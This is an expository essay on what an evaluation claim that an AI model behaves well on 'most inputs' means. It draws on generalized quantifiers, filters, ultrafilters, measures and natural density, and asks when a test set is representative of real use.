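# What a test set can show about "most inputs": the meaning of "most" and the conditions for a representative evaluation

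## What a claim about "most inputs" leaves open

Companies that build large language models, the AI systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, test each model before release and publish the results. A tester gives the model a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, grades the responses and reports what share was acceptable. People who rely on the model want to know how it will behave on requests that nobody tried. Developers and testers often use the test results to claim, in these or similar words, that the model behaves well on "most inputs".

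Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the report on testing published with the model, says that the model "rarely over-refused benign requests", which amounts to a claim that it answered most of them. For an older model, Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic reported in 2025 that 98.76% (±0.29 percentage points) of responses to requests that break its usage policy were harmless, in tests run only in English. This figure is more exact than "rarely", but a reader still has to ask what it is a percentage of and whether next month's users will send similar requests.

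### The parts of the claim

An *input* is everything the model receives in one case, whether that is a prompt, a conversation so far, or a task with its files and tools. A *property* is a condition that an input meets or fails depending on how the model responds to it, such as "the model refuses" or "the model answers correctly". One can treat a property as the set of inputs that meet it. The *evaluation set* is the finite set of inputs on which the model is tested. The *target distribution* is the probability distribution over inputs that the claim is about, such as the distribution of next month's user requests.

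*Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) uses nearly the same set-up: a domain of inputs that is usually very large or even infinite, a distribution over that domain, a model, and a score for each response. The model's true score is its average score over the distribution, which a test can only estimate. A yes-or-no property is the case where every score is 0 or 1.

A claim about "most inputs" is neither true nor false until someone specifies which inputs it covers and what counts as "most" of them. Readers also need to know how the tester picked the evaluation set before they can treat the test results as evidence for the claim. Published claims often leave out at least one of these three things.

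### The textbook meaning of "most"

Logicians and linguists do have a standard definition, and it works by counting. "Most A are B" is true when more A are B than are not:

|A ∩ B| > |A − B|

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Generalized Quantifiers* (2005) lists "most" among the generalized quantifiers, which logicians developed by generalizing the two quantifiers of ordinary logic, "for all" and "there exists". Each quantifier of this kind is a relation between sets. "All A are B" holds when every A is a B, "some A are B" when at least one A is a B, and "most A are B" when more A are B than are not. For testing, A is the set of inputs and B is the set of things that have the property.

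"Most" needs the larger family because first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists", cannot express it. *The meaning of "most" for visual question answering models* (Kuhnle and Copestake, 2018) gives two other definitions. Under the first, most A are B if more than half of the A are B. The second uses pairing instead of numbers, so most A are B if pairing off the A that are B with the A that are not leaves only A that are B unpaired. All of these definitions agree on finite sets.

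Definitions of "most" that rely on counting can fail on infinite sets, and there are infinitely many prompts if a prompt may have any length. Two out of every three whole numbers are not one more than a multiple of three, so it seems natural to say that most whole numbers are not. *Natural Density and the Quantifier "Most"* (Topal and Çevik, 2019) shows that the counting definitions make this statement false, because the numbers that are one more than a multiple of three and the numbers that are not form infinite sets of the same size. The "more than half" definition even makes "most numbers are numbers" false, because half of a countable infinity is the same infinity. The paper instead takes the share among the first n numbers and lets n grow, which gives the expected two thirds. This method relies on the natural order of the numbers. Prompts have no such order, and a different ordering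 can give a different share.

Real models cap the length of an input, so the set of possible inputs is finite. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, there are 10^500 possible prompts that are 100 fragments long, and nearly all of them are gibberish. If all of these prompts count equally, "the model behaves well on most inputs" is a claim about how the model responds to gibberish.

### A thousand types of request

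Reasonable readings of "most inputs" can differ widely. Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 types of request. The 100 common types each account for 0.9% of the traffic, or 90% in total. The other 900 are rare and each account for about 0.011%, or 10% in total. The assistant handles all the common types and 300 of the rare ones.

The assistant handles 400 of the 1,000 types, or 40%, so "the assistant handles most types" is false. It handles all of the 90% of traffic that comes from common types and a third of the remaining 10%, for a total of 93.3%. The claim that it handles "most inputs" is therefore true if "most" means more than half of the traffic, or even more than nine tenths. It is also true if "most" means "at least every common type".

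Now let one common type fail.

| Meaning of "most" | All common types and 300 rare ones handled | One common type fails |
|---|---|---|
| More types handled than not | 40%: false | 39.9%: false |
| At least 90% of traffic handled | 93.3%: true | 92.4%: true |
| Every common type handled | true | false |

Under the traffic reading, a set of inputs counts as "most" if its weight is above a threshold (mathematicians call such an assignment of weights a measure). Under the third reading, it counts as "most" if it belongs to a designated family of large sets, here all the sets that contain the 100 common types (a simple case of what logicians call a filter). Which reading is more suitable depends on how serious a failure would be. If a bank's assistant fails on the common type "my card has been stolen", its score under the traffic reading falls only from 93.3% to 92.4%, which hardly reflects the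 seriousness of the fault, whereas under the third reading the assistant does not pass. However, an assistant that failed all 900 rare types would pass under the third reading, even though it would get one request in ten wrong.

The traffic reading also doesn't specify the claim's *tolerance*, written ε, which is the greatest weight of failing inputs the claim allows. The assistant fails on 6.7% of traffic, so the claim is true at a tolerance of 10% and false at 5%.

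Counting disagrees with the other definitions because it ignores which types the assistant handles, a property that logicians regard as a virtue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes logical quantifiers as topic-neutral, meaning that the truth of a quantified statement depends only on how many things fall in each set, not on which things they are. If the assistant starts failing one common type and starts handling one rare type, the count stays at 400, but the traffic share drops by almost a full point and "every common type" becomes false. In this example, a common type accounts for 81 times as much traffic as a rare one, but each adds one to the count.

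The share by count also depends on how the list divides inputs into types. Suppose an analyst splits each common type into 20 narrower ones and leaves the rare types alone. The list now has 2,900 types, the assistant handles 2,300 of them, and the share by count rises from 40% to 79.3%. The assistant and its users haven't changed, and the traffic share is still 93.3%.

Real use is lopsided enough for the example to matter in practice. Talwar cites an analysis by Eloundou and colleagues in which over 30% of real ChatGPT prompts fell into 66 tasks. He also reports that, of 3.46 million distinct words on Reddit, 1,000 account for nearly three quarters of all occurrences and 10,000 for nearly 93%. A speech program that could pronounce only those 10,000 would handle about 0.3% of the distinct words but most of the text.

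### Which inputs the claim covers

When someone says "most students smoke," they usually mean a particular group, such as the students of one university, and the listener understands this without being told. Claims about "most inputs" to a model also assume a particular group, but that group is easier to get wrong. "Inputs" may or may not include requests in Swahili, requests from children, or prompts that an attacker has spent a week refining.

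The choice of inputs matters because widening or narrowing the set can make a true "most" claim false or a false one true. Improving the model doesn't carry the same risk. If most A are B, then most A are still B after B grows, so a model that handles most inputs in a fixed set will still do so if it learns to handle more without losing any. In the example, the assistant handles 100% of common requests but only a third of rare ones, whether one counts types or traffic. A user who sends only rare requests therefore sees it fail two times out of three, while the developer can truthfully report an overall success rate of 93.3%.

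Specifying a target distribution settles what "most inputs" means, but the choice of distribution must still be defended. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) treats that choice as an empirical question, because what users type next depends on their own choices, the model's earlier responses and the interface. Future inputs may therefore not follow the specified probabilities. If people in the example discover new uses and the rare types grow from 10% of traffic to 40%, the assistant handles 73.3% of inputs, even though its abilities have not changed. The paper accepts that a bounded workflow can support a defensible distribution. A tool that only sorts incoming invoices is a better candidate than an open-ended chatbot.

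### How the tester picked the inputs

Several testers could examine the 1,000-type assistant honestly and report very different scores. A tester who tries one prompt of each type will get 40%. One who draws prompts at random from the traffic will get 93.3% on average. One who tests only the common types will get 100%, and one who collects only requests the assistant has already failed may get close to zero.

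Developers do build difficult sets of that kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes safety tests built around real conversations in which the company's existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. OpenAI built these tests because easier ones had stopped showing differences between models, and it warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Its earlier card for GPT-5.5 includes separate alignment tests with prompts that OpenAI does describe as representative of external ChatGPT use. A failure rate from one kind of set should not be used as an estimate of the failure rate on the other.

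Evaluators have begun to give these quantities separate names. *New Report*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in February 2026, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the fixed questions of a test, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The two estimates may be similar, but their margins of error differ because only generalized accuracy includes the extra uncertainty from the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

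The same test runs can also answer more than one question. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) distinguishes average success on the tester's mix of tasks from success on a stated target population, which the tester can get by reweighting the results. The tester who found 40% with one prompt per type can multiply each result by that type's share of traffic and add the products to get 93.3%. Reweighting works only for types the test contains, so the tester who tried only the common types can't use it to find out what happens on the rare ones.

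*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes the general point in terms of harm, for tests in which people deliberately attack a model: if the test prompts follow one distribution and real use follows another, a test without failures shows nothing about real use without an assumption that links the two. The word "representative" is supposed to supply that link, so it needs a definition. An evaluation set is *representative*, relative to a meaning of "most" and a class of properties, when the result on the set matches the truth about all inputs for every property in the class, either exactly or within a stated error.

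The 100 common types are exactly representative if "most inputs" means "every common type". If it means a share of traffic, they are representative to within 10 points, because the rare types make up only 10% of traffic. If it means a share of types by count, they could be off by as much as 90 points, and in the example they are off by 60. When the tester draws inputs at random, there is also an *error probability*, written δ, which is the chance that the sampling procedure supports a false claim.

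### When an input "meets" a property

All of this assumes that each input either has the property or doesn't. That assumption fits language models poorly, because they normally generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a refusal one time and a full answer the next.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how often this happens. He took 876 harmful prompts from two public collections and ran each one 20 times on each of four models, with five random seeds at each of four settings of *temperature*, which controls how random the word choice is. Another language model graded every response as a refusal, a partial answer or compliance. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, received more than one label. Even at temperature zero, which should remove the randomness, 5% to 12% did, partly because of the hardware and partly because the grader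 was inconsistent. These were small models, of 7 to 12 billion parameters, and the rates may well be different for the largest current systems, but the problem of definition is the same at any size.

Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models, refused in 83.1% of all responses. But only 68% of the prompts received the same label all 20 times, so the model refused at most 68% of them every time. "The model refuses most of these prompts" is true by both measures, but "the model refuses at least 80% of them" depends on whether the model must refuse a prompt every time or only usually. The results also depend on the grader, since the share of prompts with mixed labels fell from 32% to 27.3% with a different grading model.

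An average score can hide this distinction. NIST describes two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models scored roughly 83%. On one set, the models were fairly consistent on each question and varied more from question to question, while on the other the reverse was true. In the extreme case, one model would answer 83% of the questions correctly every time, and another would answer every question correctly 83% of the time. The second model handles every question if "handles" means "gets it right more often than not", but none if it means "never gets it wrong".

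The stricter definition makes sense where someone can keep trying. In its tests with attackers who adapt over a conversation, OpenAI counts the Astra model as successful against n attempts only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. For a user who asks once, the chance of a good response is the more natural measure. Under either definition, the inputs that have the property again form a definite set, provided the tester also fixes the temperature, the number of tries, the pass mark and the grader before seeing the results.

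## "Most" as membership in a family of large sets

In the example of the 1,000 request types, interpreting "most" as "at least every common type" relied on a designated family of large sets. Logicians developed this approach for sentences such as "birds generally fly", which people accept even though they know that penguins don't fly.

### From negligible exceptions to large sets

Veloso (2002), in *On a Logic for ‘Almost All’ and ‘Generic’ Reasoning*, starts with the exceptions. He paraphrases "birds generally fly" as "very few birds do not fly" and asks when a set of exceptions is small enough to be *negligible*. He proposes three conditions:

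1. The empty set is negligible.
2. Every subset of a negligible set is negligible.
3. The union of two negligible sets is negligible.

For the assistant, we can call a set of types negligible if it contains only rare types. The empty set is negligible because it contains no common type. Removing types from a negligible set can't introduce a common one, and neither can merging two negligible sets.

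A set is then *large* if everything outside it forms a negligible set. Rewritten for large sets, the three conditions become:

1. The set of all inputs is large.
2. Every set that contains a large set is large.
3. The intersection of two large sets is large.

A family of sets that meets these conditions and excludes the empty set is called a *filter*. If the empty set were large, every set would be large too, and "most inputs have the property" would be true even when no input has it.

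The truth condition is short. Given a filter F,

"most x are φ" is true if and only if {x : φ(x)} ∈ F.

Veloso writes the left-hand side as ∇x φ(x), where ∇ is a new quantifier, weaker than "for all" and stronger than "there exists". If all inputs have a property then most do, and if most do then at least one does.

The third condition has the strongest consequences. Suppose most requests get a correct answer and most get a polite one. Under a filter, most then get an answer that is both correct and polite. The same holds for any finite number of properties, because the union of finitely many negligible sets is still negligible. This can fail if "most" only means that the total weight of the exceptions is below some limit, since enough small sets of exceptions can together exceed it (as in the lottery paradox, where each ticket will almost certainly lose but one must win).

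### Filters with a core and free filters

The large sets in the assistant example are all the sets that contain the 100 common types. Those 100 types are the smallest large set, or *core*, and mathematicians call a filter with a core "principal". "Most types are handled" then means "every type in the core is handled". Veloso credits the linguist Hans Kamp with the intuitive reading that a large set contains all the typical elements. On this reading, if a filter has a core, the core is the set of typical inputs.

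*Homogenousness and Specificity* (2019) uses the term *medium size* for sets that are neither large nor negligible. If the assistant handles 99 of the 100 common types and all 900 rare ones, the set it handles has medium size, so "most types are handled" and "most types are not handled" are both false. Almost every set of types has medium size. Of the 2^1000 sets of types, 2^900 are large and 2^900 are negligible, which together make up one in 2^99 of all sets.

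Some filters have no core. For example, suppose a set of natural numbers is negligible if it is finite, so that "most" means "all but finitely many". Then most numbers are greater than 1,000, and most do not divide 60, since only 12 do. *A Logical Approach to Qualitative Reasoning with 'Several'* (Veloso, 2001) uses the divisors of 60 as an example of a small set. For any number n, the set of all numbers except n is large, so no number belongs to every large set. A filter with this property is called a *free filter*. It can't have a core, because removing a number from a large set always leaves a smaller large set.

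The textbook definition of "most" gives this same filter on the natural numbers. All infinite sets of natural numbers have the same size, so a set can outnumber its complement only if the complement is finite. The definition therefore failed on Topal and Çevik's example, where one number in three was an exception.

"All but finitely many" is a bad definition of "most" for prompts. Even if prompts can have any length, only finitely many have up to a million words from a fixed vocabulary, so all of those together count as negligible. A model could therefore fail on every prompt anyone will ever send and still behave well on "most prompts".

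### Why every filter on a finite set has a core

Free filters are impossible when the set of inputs is finite, as it is for real models. The proof takes only a few steps.

Let F be a filter on a finite set of inputs. A finite set has finitely many subsets, so F has finitely many members. Let C be the intersection of all of them. We can form C by intersecting one member at a time, and each result belongs to F by the third condition, so C belongs to F. C isn't empty, because the empty set isn't in F. Every large set contains C, because C is the intersection of all the large sets, and every set that contains C is large by the second condition, so C is the core.

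A filter-based claim about "most inputs" to a real model is therefore always a claim about every input in some core, even if the person making it hasn't worked out what the core is. Anyone who thinks that no single prompt out of 10^500 can matter to what "most" means can't use a filter to define it. If each prompt is negligible by itself, the third condition makes any two of them negligible together, then any three, and eventually the whole set, which is impossible.

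### Ultrafilters

Veloso wants the criterion to settle every case, so he adds a fourth condition, that for any set, either the set or its complement is large. They can't both be large, since their intersection is empty. A filter that meets this condition is called an *ultrafilter*. Under an ultrafilter, no set is of medium size, so "it is not true that most inputs pass" is equivalent to "most inputs fail".

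*Ultrafilter logic* is first-order logic with the quantifier ∇ and axioms that express the four conditions. Veloso proves that its rules derive exactly the sentences that follow from given premises under every ultrafilter. He also proves that the new rules add no conclusions without ∇ to those that already follow from premises without ∇.

These are attractive properties for a logic, but on a finite set an ultrafilter isn't a believable meaning of "most". Suppose its core C contained two inputs, a and b. The set {a} isn't large, because it lacks b and so doesn't contain C. The complement of {a} isn't large either, because it lacks a. This breaks the fourth condition, so C can only have one member. The 1,000 request types therefore have 1,000 ultrafilters, one for each type. If C's only member is "my card has been stolen", then "the assistant handles most types" means only that it handles reports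 of stolen cards, regardless of how it does on the other 999 types.

Free ultrafilters exist on the natural numbers, although the standard proof relies on the axiom of choice and doesn't produce an example. Such an ultrafilter must count either the even numbers or the odd numbers as large, and the axioms don't determine which. Carnielli and Grácio (2008), in *Modulated Logics and Flexible Reasoning*, report that Veloso himself considered the fourth condition probably the least intuitive. He defended it by arguing that the universe has so much weight that, if finitely many sets cover it, at least one of them must have considerable weight too. This is a good reason to count the even numbers or the odd numbers as important, but the two seem equally important, and an ultrafilter has to reject one.

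### Weak filters

The logician Karl Schlechta proposed a weaker definition in the 1990s while studying *defaults*, which are rules such as "normally, birds fly" that people apply unless they learn of an exception. He treated "normally" as a generalized quantifier, so the rule means roughly that all birds in some important subset fly. He needed a general idea of a large subset for this, and he found that the definition of a filter is stricter than the everyday idea.

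Ordinary majorities don't form a filter because they fail the third condition. Let a set of request types be large if it contains more than half of the 1,000 types. Suppose the assistant answers types 1 to 600 correctly and types 401 to 1,000 politely. Most types get a correct answer and most get a polite one, but only the 200 types from 401 to 600 get an answer that is both.

A *weak filter* keeps the first two conditions but only requires that any two large sets overlap. Given the second condition, this is the same as requiring that a set and its complement are never both large. If two large sets had nothing in common, each would lie inside the other's complement, so that complement would also be large. Weakening the definition further seems hard to justify, because "most inputs pass" and "most inputs fail" could then both be true.

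The choice between a filter and a weak filter depends on whether one wants to combine "most" claims. *Roadmap for preferential logics* (Gabbay and Schlechta, 2018) pairs the third condition with the inference rule AND: if A normally implies B and A normally implies C, then A normally implies both. *In conjunction with qualitative probability* (Fernando, 1998) describes the same choice for propositions, which is whether two propositions that are each acceptable must be acceptable together.

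The two results about finite sets also don't extend to weak filters. Suppose there are only three request types, and call a set large if it contains at least two of them. Any two large sets overlap, but the three pairs have no type in common, so there is no core. For every set, either the set or its complement is large, but which one is large doesn't depend on a single type. The proof for filters fails here because the intersection of two large sets may not be large.

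### "Most" of a part

Claims about models often concern one kind of input, such as "most medical requests get a safe answer". This is not equivalent to "for most requests, if the request is medical, the answer is safe", as Veloso shows with a parallel example. "For most birds, if it is a penguin, it flies" means only that most birds are either non-penguins or fliers, which is true if penguins are a negligible share of birds, whether or not any penguin flies.

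The same thing happens with the assistant, which handles only 300 of the 900 rare types. The sentence "for most types, if the type is rare, the assistant handles it" has 600 exceptions. All of them are rare and therefore negligible, so the sentence is true. It would still mislead a user who sends only rare requests.

Veloso's solution is to give each part its own family of large sets. If the part is itself large, we can count a subset as large in the part whenever it is large in the whole. If the part isn't large, none of its subsets is large in the whole, so someone has to decide separately what a phrase like "most rare types" means.

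An input can also belong to two parts at once. Veloso discusses a well-known puzzle in which Quakers are generally pacifists, Republicans generally aren't, and Richard Nixon was both. In his logic, nothing follows about Republican Quakers without information about their relative size. If they form a large part of the Quakers, then they too are generally pacifists. If they form a large part of both groups, the premises contradict each other. Similarly, an evaluator who knows that a model does well on most requests in Swahili and badly on most legal requests can't yet say how it does on legal requests in Swahili.

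### The order of two "most" quantifiers

Swapping two "for all" quantifiers, or two "there exists" quantifiers, doesn't change the meaning of a sentence, but Veloso shows that swapping two "most" quantifiers can. His counterexample uses the natural numbers, the relation m ≤ n and an ultrafilter in which no finite set is large. The "all but finitely many" filter gives the same result.

- *For most m, most n satisfy m ≤ n.* If m is 5, then every n satisfies this except 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Whatever m is, there are only finitely many exceptions, so the sentence is true.
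- *For most n, most m satisfy m ≤ n.* If n is 5, only the six numbers from 0 to 5 satisfy this. Whatever n is, only finitely many m do, so the sentence is false.

Many inputs to a language model also have two parts: a *system prompt*, which holds the developer's standing instructions, and a message from the user. Suppose that both can have any length, and that a model behaves well exactly when the message is at least as long as the system prompt. For any given system prompt, only finitely many messages are too short, so under most system prompts the model behaves well on most messages. But for any given message, all but finitely many system prompts are too long, so it is false that on most messages the model behaves well under most system prompts.

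The problem disappears if both parts are finite and "most" comes from a filter for each. Both sentences then mean that the model behaves well for every system prompt in one core combined with every message in the other. With majorities, however, the order matters even in a table of nine cases:

| | Message 1 | Message 2 | Message 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt 1 | good | good | bad |
| System prompt 2 | good | bad | good |
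| System prompt 3 | bad | bad | bad |

Under two of the three system prompts, the model behaves well on two of the three messages, so "under most system prompts, it behaves well on most messages" is true. But it behaves well under most system prompts only on message 1, so "on most messages, it behaves well under most system prompts" is false. The first claim is true even though the model behaves badly in five of the nine cases.

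### Families for "many" and "a good number"

Carnielli and Grácio put these definitions into a common framework, which they call *modulated logics*. Each logic adds one quantifier to first-order logic and interprets that quantifier with a chosen family of non-empty sets. Carnielli and Grácio examine four families, one each for "more than half", "many", "a good number of" and "almost all".

| Family | Is every set containing a large set large? | Must two large sets overlap? | Is their intersection large? | Is a set or its complement always large? |
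|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upward-closed family ("many") | yes | no | no | no |
| Weak filter, such as "more than half" of a finite set | yes | yes | no | no |
| Filter | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Ultrafilter ("almost all") | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Reduced topology ("a good number of") | no | yes | yes | no |

"Many" is weaker than "most" because a set and its complement can both contain many members, as the even and odd natural numbers do. In his paper on "several", Veloso proposes the same kind of family. He notes that several Brazilians shave their beards and several shave their legs, but hardly any do both. He also imagines a socialite who hears that interesting parties are the ones celebrities attend, so a set of guests counts if it includes some celebrities. An evaluator might judge failures the same way. If "most types are handled" means "every common type is handled", one common type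 among the failures makes the claim false.

The family for "a good number of" is meant for properties that are widespread without being large. Carnielli and Grácio call it a *reduced topology*. It contains the unions and intersections of its members, but not necessarily every set that contains one of them. Their example is the rational numbers, which occur in every interval of the real line. The irrational numbers do too, but the family can't include both sets because they have no number in common. The family is also a poor choice for test results, because a model that learned to handle more inputs could no longer count as handling "a good number" of them.

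Carnielli and Grácio also give a technical reason to look beyond counting. They use a 1957 theorem by Andrzej Mostowski to argue that no system of rules can derive all the valid sentences about "more than half". The logics for their other three families have complete systems of rules. Carnielli and Grácio don't recommend any of the four families for every purpose.

### Who decides which sets are large

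None of these definitions explains why a set counts as large. If the 100 common types form a large set, the axioms imply that any set containing them is large too. But they give a developer no reason to choose those 100 types over, say, the 50 types where a mistake would do the most harm.

Veloso replies that the axioms are meant to describe a whole class of notions, as the axioms for groups do in algebra. He thinks probability theory is an even better comparison, because it is mainly used to calculate some probabilities from others and leaves its users to assign the first ones. Whether most birds with beaks have wings is, in his words, an "ornithological, rather than logical" matter.

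One of his theorems shows that if no premise contains "most", then "most x are φ" follows from the premises only if "all x are φ" follows too. If the premises allow even one exception, they also allow an ultrafilter in which a set is large exactly when it contains that exception, and the set of x that are φ is then not large. Someone who wants to conclude that most inputs have a property, without showing that all of them do, therefore needs a premise about which sets are large.

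The reply defends the logic well, but the comparison with probability holds only partly for claims about AI models. People who disagree about how often users will report a stolen card next month can settle the question by counting the reports. Counting won't settle whether such reports belong in the core, because that depends on how bad people think a failure would be. A developer who uses "most" in this sense should therefore publish the core along with the claim.

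## "Most" as weight above a threshold

The other meaning of "most" replaces the family of large sets with weights. A *measure* μ assigns each set of inputs a weight between 0 and 1. The set of all inputs weighs 1, and if two sets don't overlap, their union weighs as much as the two together. With ε as the tolerance, the truth condition is:

"most x are φ" is true if and only if μ({x : φ(x)}) ≥ 1 − ε.

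The traffic reading in the example of the 1,000 request types has this form, where μ weights each type by its share of traffic. The types that the assistant handles have a total weight of 93.3%.

A measure also gives a meaning to claims about a part of the inputs, which a filter can leave open. "Most A are B" compares the weight of the A that are B with the weight of all the A:

μ(A ∩ B) / μ(A) ≥ 1 − ε.

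Rare requests make up 10% of the total weight, and the assistant handles a third of that 10%, so "the assistant handles most rare requests" is false at any tolerance below two thirds. The formula applies to every part with weight above zero.

At zero tolerance, the definition produces a filter. If two sets each have weight 1, their exceptions have weight 0, so their intersection also has weight 1. When the set of inputs is finite, the core of this filter is the set of inputs with positive weight, so "most" means "every input that has any chance of occurring". With a tolerance above zero but below one half, the definition guarantees only a weak filter, like the one ordinary majorities form.

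Anyone who uses this definition has to choose a threshold and a measure.

### How high the threshold should be

The textbook definition of "most" is "more than half". Retoré (2012) rejects this definition in *Variable types for meaning assembly*. He argues that if a candidate wins an election by 53% to 47%, nobody can say that most of the electors voted for the winner. He also thinks that the threshold depends on the subject. If 70% of students caught the flu, that may be enough to say that most of them did, but 70% may not be enough to say that most students passed an exam.

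Studies of how people use the word support at least the first point. According to the blog Shape of Code, when writers use "most" for a known percentage, the percentages cluster around 80 to 85%. *Most, but not more than half, is proportion-dependent* (Ramotowska, Steinert-Threlkeld and colleagues, 2020) estimated each participant's thresholds for "most" and "more than half". Only the threshold for "most" varied from person to person.

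Linguists disagree about whether the higher bar is part of the meaning of "most" or something listeners add. *Most vs More Than Half* describes one group of explanations in which "most" and "more than half" have the same truth conditions, and "most" only suggests a larger share, much as "some guests left" suggests that not all did. Such suggestions usually disappear under negation, so "it isn't true that some guests left" means that none did. Denić and Szymanik (2022), in *Are Most and More Than Half Truth-Conditionally Equivalent?*, therefore tested "most" in negative sentences. In two experiments, it kept the meaning "significantly more than half", which they take as evidence that the higher bar is part of the meaning.

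For claims about AI models, it matters more that readers interpret "most" differently than why they tend to require more than a bare majority. A developer whose model handles 55% of requests can truthfully say "most" by the textbook definition, but many readers will imagine a much better model. Ordinary usage is also too lenient for many purposes, since a model that handles 85% of a million requests still fails on 150,000 of them.

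A stated tolerance removes the ambiguity, and Retoré's point about the exam suggests that the tolerance should depend on how serious a failure is. At a tolerance of 1%, a model can fail on 10,000 requests in a million. That may be acceptable if a failure is a clumsy sentence, but not if it is a wrong dose of medicine.

Kuyper and Terwijn (2013) point out in *Model Theory of Measure Spaces and Probability Logic* that at ε = 1/2, either Q or its negation always holds of "most" things, because one of the two sets must weigh at least half. In an exact tie, both hold. "More than half" therefore needs a strict inequality, μ > 1/2, instead of the "at least" in the general definition.

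### Natural density

On a finite set of N inputs, counting is a measure that gives each input a weight of 1/N. An infinite set has no N to divide by. Comparing sizes doesn't help either, because the numbers of the form 3k + 1 in the example from Topal and Çevik can be paired one to one with all the numbers not of that form.

Their repair, the limiting share among the first n numbers, is called *natural density*. For a set A, it is:

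d(A) = lim (n → ∞) |A ∩ {1, …, n}| / n

Numbers of the form 3k + 1 make up 4 of the first 10 numbers, 34 of the first 100 and 334 of the first 1,000. Their share approaches one third, so the share of the other numbers approaches two thirds. Retoré reads a textbook's statement that "most numbers are not prime" in the same way. Primes make up 25 of the first 100 numbers, 168 of the first 1,000 and 78,498 of the first million, and their share approaches zero.

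The limit doesn't always exist, as Topal and Çevik acknowledge. For example, numbers whose first digit is 1 make up 11.1% of the numbers up to 999, 55.6% of those up to 1,999, and 11.1% again of those up to 9,999. The share keeps swinging between about one ninth and five ninths, so density doesn't determine whether most numbers start with a digit other than 1.

For prompts, the swings can be much wider. Suppose we list all prompts from a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments, shorter ones first. Once the list includes every prompt of up to n fragments, 99.999% of them have exactly n fragments. Prompts with an even number of fragments therefore make up almost the whole list when n is even and almost none of it when n is odd. If a model behaved well on all even-length prompts and no others, its density of good behavior wouldn't exist.

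Density also depends on the order of the list. Suppose we list two numbers of the form 3k + 1, then one other number, and repeat: 1, 4, 2, 7, 10, 3, 13, 16, 5 and so on. Every number still appears exactly once, but those of the form 3k + 1 now make up two thirds of the list instead of one third. *Most-Intersection of Countable Sets* (Çevik and Topal, 2020) applies density to strings of symbols by assuming an order such as the lexicographic one. For prompts, there is no reason to prefer alphabetical order to, say, order by date of first use.

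Finally, every finite set has density zero. Topal and Çevik note that their definition makes "most of the numbers 1, 2 and 3 are numbers" false, because both densities it compares are zero, so they restrict it to infinite sets. All the prompts people will ever send form a finite set, so they don't affect natural density, just as they didn't affect the "all but finitely many" filter.

### No uniform distribution on an infinite list

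In standard probability theory, no probability distribution can treat infinitely many prompts equally, because probability measures are *countably additive*. This means that if we split a set into an infinite list of pieces, the weights of the pieces add up to the weight of the set.

The weights of all the prompts should add up to 1, which is impossible if there are infinitely many prompts and each has the same weight c. The University of Pittsburgh course notes *HPS 0628 Paradox* present the choice of c as a dilemma. If c is zero, the weights add up to zero. If c is greater than zero, finitely many prompts together already weigh more than 1 (at c = 0.001, it takes 1,001 of them).

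The argument applies only when the inputs can be put on a list, as prompts can, since there are only finitely many of each length. It doesn't apply to the points between 0 and 1 on a line, because no list can include them all. Each of those points can have zero weight even though the whole interval has weight 1.

Some philosophers and mathematicians would rather change the theory. The statistician Bruno de Finetti claimed that a uniform distribution over the natural numbers should make sense, even though it violates countable additivity. Bartha accepts that the axiom may plausibly fail here but argues that such exceptions can be identified and kept separate from ordinary applications. Wenmackers (2023) discusses four alternative systems that allow a fair lottery on the natural numbers, a problem cosmologists also face when reasoning about eternal inflation.

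One alternative gives each number an infinitesimal weight, larger than zero but smaller than every positive real number. *Indeterminacy of fair infinite lotteries* (Kremer, 2014) examines a construction of this type by Wenmackers and Leon Horsten, in which each free ultrafilter on the natural numbers determines a different measure. The choice of ultrafilter makes only an infinitesimal difference to the weight of the even numbers, but it can make a large difference for a set whose share of the first n numbers keeps fluctuating as n grows. The numbers that start with 1, for example, can weigh about one ninth under one ultrafilter and about five ninths under another. The construction gives no reason to prefer either, and such an arbitrary choice would be hard to accept in a claim about a product.

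### Where the weights come from

Real models cap the length of an input, so a uniform distribution over inputs exists, but it gives nearly all the weight to gibberish. Suppose that at each point in a prompt, only one in 1,000 word fragments continues it sensibly. Sensible prompts of 100 fragments then make up one in 10^300 of all prompts of that length. Even if "most inputs" allows failure on only one input in a trillion, a model could fail on every sensible prompt and still meet that standard. Nearly all sampled prompts would also be as long as the model allows, since longer prompts vastly outnumber shorter ones.

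Unequal weights are easy to define, even on an infinite set. We could give prompts of one fragment a total weight of 1/2, prompts of two fragments 1/4, prompts of three fragments 1/8 and so on, and divide each total equally among the prompts of that length. This is a valid probability distribution, but it puts more than 99.9% of the weight on prompts of at most ten fragments, most of them gibberish. Countless other distributions are also valid, so choosing between them requires a reason from outside the mathematics.

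The reason for choosing particular weights usually comes from how the system is used. If each input's weight is its expected share of next month's requests, the total weight of the failing inputs is the chance that a randomly chosen request fails. People can check these weights against records, at least for past months.

Weighting inputs by use still leaves more than one possible measure. Suppose an assistant has ten users. Nine of them send 10 requests each and get only good answers, while the tenth sends 910 requests and gets only bad ones. If every request has equal weight, the assistant's success rate is 9%. If every user has equal weight, it is 90%. "The assistant handles most requests" is a poor summary of the second figure, because that figure gives equal weight to users, not requests.

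The weights in a measure can also reflect harm. A bank could count each report of a stolen card 100 times and every other request once, then rescale the weights to add up to 1. In the 1,000-type example, the assistant's score would be 96.5% if it handled those reports and 48.9% if it didn't. Under plain traffic weights, the same fault lowers the score by less than one point. But the new score is no longer the chance that a random request succeeds, so a developer who publishes it should publish the weights too.

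### Logics with a weighted "for all"

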